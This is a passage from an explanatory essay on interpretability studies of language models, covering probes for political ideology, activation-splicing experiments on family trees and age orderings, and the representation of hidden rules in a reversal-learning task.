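The backwards-spelling scores are close to the 0.75 that party labels alone could give. A politician's name evidently activates some political information even when the task doesn't need it. Nourji concludes that the probes partly detect associations with individual politicians, such as their party or reputation, and that isolating ideology would require controlling for party or country.

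The European scores are lower. The age of the data isn't the main reason, because US Congresses from the same years scored between 0.80 and 0.87. The models may have read less about European members, or the European left–right dimension may not match the American one. However, the heads that predicted best were largely the same in both cases. Across all heads, the European and American rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 with each other, but at 0.48 to 0.62 with the ranking from backwards spelling. This suggests the political prompts evoke something shared between the two systems, beyond what the names alone evoke.

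### Whether the spacing means anything

Kim and colleagues also trained probes on altered versions of the scores. Cubing a score keeps the order of the politicians but changes the gaps between them. The rank correlation for the cubed scores was still about 0.84, while R² fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The drop in R² suggests that the models space politicians roughly as DW-NOMINATE does.

Party labels could produce the same drop. For example, four politicians might have scores of −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. A probe that detects only party does best by predicting −0.6 for the two on the left and 0.6 for the two on the right. Its R² is 0.90. Cubing the scores gives −0.512, −0.064, 0.064 and 0.512. The best predictions become −0.288 and 0.288, and R² falls to 0.62. R² therefore drops by about a third even though the probe has no information about gaps within a party.

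News outlets provide better evidence for a general left–right code. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements from 400 outlets and applied the probes fitted to politicians, without refitting them. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced groups of analysts judge individual articles. Averaging the predictions of 32 heads gave rank correlations of 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. Outlets have no voting scores to memorise and the ratings don't come from votes, so neither memorised scores nor the voting model can explain the match. The result doesn't establish a graded scale, however, because a code that recorded only which party an outlet's coverage favours could also carry over from politicians to outlets.

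A score built from votes can therefore validate the claim that a model's activations contain information that predicts how politicians new to the probe have voted, though the model has probably read about all of them. It can't show that politics has one dimension or that equal differences in score are equal differences in ideology, because the people who built the scale made those choices. Kim and colleagues warn that a single axis may work less well in less polarised countries, where a mixture of several extreme positions might describe a politician better.

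They also tested whether the models use these directions. They pushed the best heads' activations along the probes' directions while the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the essays' political slant, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample. Larger pushes towards the conservative end tended to produce more conservative essays. The correlation between push and slant was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. It was higher for immigration and abortion than for free speech.

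This shows that the direction influences the slant of the text, but, unlike in Othello, nobody can say exactly what the output should be after a given push. Voting offers a more definite prediction, but the evidence there is less favourable. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, Zhang, 2025) found that a direction of this kind carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating voting preferences, so an axis that predicts legislators' voting records doesn't necessarily control what a model predicts about voting.

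### Splicing two family trees

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, do not need a constructed scale. They describe a few relationships in the prompt and ask about others that follow from them, so they can deduce the right answers without measuring any positions.

They tested 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things and asked about a relationship it hadn't stated. There were 14 settings of four types:

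- family trees and lines of descent
- orderings, such as company rank, age, height and position from east to west
- interactions, such as one gene activating or repressing another (repressing a repressor amounts to activation)
- equivalence between propositions or between variables

The models received no worked examples or extra training. Those with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, and they did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced ordinary names. Their success therefore doesn't depend on what they learned in training about particular names, such as Alice or Beth.

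Qin and colleagues ran what they call *mosaic experiments* to find out how the models store the relationships. For two or more prompts, they recorded a model's activations at every layer and every token of the two statements. They then replaced some of one prompt's activations with those from another and held this mosaic fixed while the model answered questions. They repeated each experiment 50 times with different names.

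In one experiment, the main prompt stated that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol. The other prompt had the same structure with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those at the first mention of Eve. If the model attaches facts to people, Eve's activations should include "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother.

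The model named Alice instead. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and still as Alice's granddaughter, although the second sentence in the mosaic mentioned Beth. Eve had apparently taken over Beth's role as the middle person in a three-generation family. When asked to name Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as one would expect if both names now filled the same role.

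The results do not fit the simpler explanation that the model keeps a numbered list of the words and interprets it only when it reads the question. Under that explanation, Beth would still be the mother in the second sentence, and Eve would have no daughter. Qin and colleagues also swapped the position information for Alice and Beth in two ways, by exchanging their activations and by recording each name at the other's place in the prompt. Neither swap had much effect on the answers.

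### Adding a role to a name

The simplest way to combine a name with a role is to add two vectors:

a(name, role) ≈ f(name) + g(role)

If this is right, moving a person from one role to another changes the activation by g(new role) − g(old role), whoever the person is. Qin and colleagues estimated this difference from two prompts that put Daisy first in one chain and last in the other. Subtracting one of Daisy's activations from the other cancels the contribution of her name and leaves the difference between the two roles. They added this vector to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's, and the model answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places in the family.

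This is stronger evidence than a probe's score, because a vector estimated from one person predictably changed the answers about others. The result held in most settings and models. All the exceptions involved orderings, for which a single coordinate would seem most natural. Qin and colleagues suggest that tokens after each name may hold a second copy of the role. The edit would have left that copy unchanged, so it would have conflicted with the new role.

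Additive roles don't imply a coordinate system. The roles "oldest", "middle" and "youngest" could be positions on a line, or three labels the model uses to track which link connects to which. The name experiments would give the same results in either case.

### The experiment that separates links from coordinates

To tell the two apart, Qin and colleagues changed a relationship instead of a name. Their setting with exact age differences shows the logic most clearly, because both prompts determine how old Cal is relative to Ann. The table puts Ann at 0 and gives everyone else's position in years:

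| Prompt | Ben | Cal | Cal compared with Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main: Ann is one year older than Ben. Ben is one year older than Cal. | −1 | −2 | Two years younger |
| Donor: Ann is one year younger than Ben. Ben is one year older than Cal. | +1 | 0 | The same age |

The second sentence is identical in both prompts. The researchers copied the activations for its final part, "is one year older than Cal", from the donor prompt into the main prompt.

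If the model stores links, the transplanted activations contain only "Ben is one year older than Cal", which is true in both prompts. The model combines this with the main prompt's link between Ann and Ben, so it should still treat Cal as two years younger than Ann. If the model works out a coordinate for each person as it reads, Cal's activations contain the coordinate 0 from the donor prompt, so the model should now treat Cal as the same age as Ann. It should also treat Cal as older than Ben, who is at −1, although both prompts state the opposite.

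Across the settings and models, answers generally followed the main prompt, as expected if the models relied on links. The models seem to have relied mainly on links even for places laid out from east to west, so the result isn't confined to domains that lack physical coordinates.

Family trees produced the clearest exceptions. When Qin and colleagues swapped the two prompts, so that the main one stated "Alice has mother Beth" and the donor "Alice has daughter Beth", some of Gemma's answers about Alice and Carol followed the donor. Another answer from the same mosaic followed the main prompt. The model also had trouble with the relationship between Beth and Carol, which was the same in both prompts, and a coordinate code predicts this kind of mistake. The researchers conclude that the activations sometimes contain both links and information the model has already combined, and they don't know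 why the model relies on one or the other.

A plot of Llama-3.1-70B's activations supports this interpretation. The activations depended on both relationships in the prompt at the second relationship word, such as "daughter", but seemed to depend mainly on the most recent relationship at Carol's name.

The experiment tests *when* a model combines relationships, which is not quite the same as whether it uses coordinates. A model could combine the two statements early and store "Carol is Alice's granddaughter" as another link, without any map, so answers that follow the donor are only weak evidence for coordinates. A model could also store links while reading and place people on a line once it sees the question. The mosaic fixes only the activations for the statements, so it can't rule this out. However, the result does count against the model working out a set of positions while reading and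 relying on them later.

The test is also less clear for ordinary comparisons. If Ann is younger than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, nobody can tell whether Ann is older than Cal. The correct answer is "Unknown", but the models often failed to give it, so it's hard to recognise when an answer follows the donor.

Three people and two statements are also few enough for a model to answer easily by following links. With twenty people, it might have to follow nineteen links to answer one question, so placing everyone on a shared line would save many more steps. A network trained on long walks, such as Baumgartner and colleagues', might be more likely to develop coordinates. The same kind of splice would test this. If one walk goes east and another goes west before both take the same step north, researchers could transplant the activations for the final point from one walk into the other and see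 which starting direction the answers follow.

### Planting a false memory

Qin and colleagues also traced how a model gets from a name to a role and back. Each earlier token supplies keys, which determine where an attention head looks, and *values*, the information the head retrieves. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model should first use Beth's name to find her role, then find her mother's role, and finally retrieve the name for that role. It would therefore need names in the keys at first and in the values later.

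The researchers tested this by averaging keys or values over many prompts with different names, which removes the names but keeps the structure. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but failed with the reverse arrangement. For family-tree questions in Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough for good performance. At some stages of the search, the model could also answer from the keys and values that the researchers had removed, so these 200 aren't the only ones that can support correct answers.

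Finally, they replaced the selected values at Alice's name with the values for Daisy from another prompt. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no single family tree fits both answers. The edit could produce this contradiction because the model looks up names separately for each question, and nothing forces the answers to be consistent. The result is also good evidence that the model uses these values, since the researchers could predict which answer would change and which name would replace the old one.

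### Inferring a hidden rule

Zeng and Wang (June 2026) examine a different kind of abstract structure in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They adapted a task that neuroscientists had used to study the human hippocampus. On each trial, a person or model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chooses left or right. A correct choice earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers reverse without warning.

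A player who learns each word separately has to discover the change four times, while one who understands that there are two opposite rules can, after a single mistake, answer correctly for words that haven't yet appeared since the switch. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first such word was significantly above chance.

People showed inference far more often than the open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and did so in only 16.2% of sessions. Stricter filtering of the human sessions probably exaggerates this gap. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions because overall accuracy was below 80%, but a model's session only needed above-chance accuracy just before the switches. In sessions with inference, people's accuracy recovered to over 90% after one mistake and the models' to about 80%. A strong recovery is partly guaranteed,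 because Zeng and Wang selected these sessions for it.

They then asked whether the activations represent the current rule separately from the word. For one measure, they fit a classifier for the rule on two of the words and tested it on the other two, much like a held-out block test. The other measure, the *parallelism score*, compares how the activation for each word changes when the rule changes. It is 1 if all the changes point in the same direction.

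| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule classified correctly on new words | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Parallelism of the rule's direction | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word identified correctly under the other rule | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The activations distinguished the words almost perfectly in both groups of sessions, so the difference between the groups is in how the activations represent the rule. This difference was clearest in the higher layers. But larger models showed inference more often, and the rule was also easier to decode from their activations, so some of the difference between sessions may be due to differences between models. Comparing sessions within each model would remove this problem.

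Zeng and Wang also trained the models on examples of the task. The models then showed inference in 76.1% of sessions, and parallelism rose from 0.48 to 0.64. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded only activations in which the rule, the response and the outcome each had a consistent direction, without training the models to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. This training had little effect when applied only to the lower layers, but produced large gains when applied to the middle or higher layers.

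This is better evidence than the correlation, but the cause remains uncertain. Rewarding a consistent direction for the rule requires labels showing which rule is in force on each trial, and training with those labels gives the model information about the task's hidden structure. The models may have improved because of that information rather than because the directions became parallel. A fair comparison would use the same labels to make the two rules easy to distinguish without making their directions parallel.

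### Whether the two studies agree

Both studies found that models can separate an abstract property from the items that have it. Qin and colleagues add a role vector to a name vector. If an activation is likewise the sum of a part for the word and a part for the rule, changing the rule shifts every word's activation by the same vector, which is what the parallelism score measures. A score of about 0.5 is far from 1, so the sum only roughly describes the activations in the reversal task. Qin and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they moved a role from one person to another and observed the answers, while Zeng and Wang measured the directions or trained the whole model to change them.

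They don't disagree about links and coordinates, because Zeng and Wang's task can't distinguish the two. It has only two hidden rules, and any two points lie on a line, so an "axis" between them has no order or spacing to test. The task also has no chain of relationships that a model could combine early or late. Zeng and Wang describe their results in terms of cognitive maps, but a simple switch between two rules would fit them equally well.

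A longer series of rules would change that. With four words, researchers could use five rules. The first would assign "left" to every word, and each later rule would change one more word to "right". If the models represent the rules on a common scale, the distance between the activations for two rules should grow with the number of steps between them. The researchers would have to check that the distances don't simply reflect how many answers two rules share, for example by replacing the words with new ones whose answers the model hasn't yet seen.
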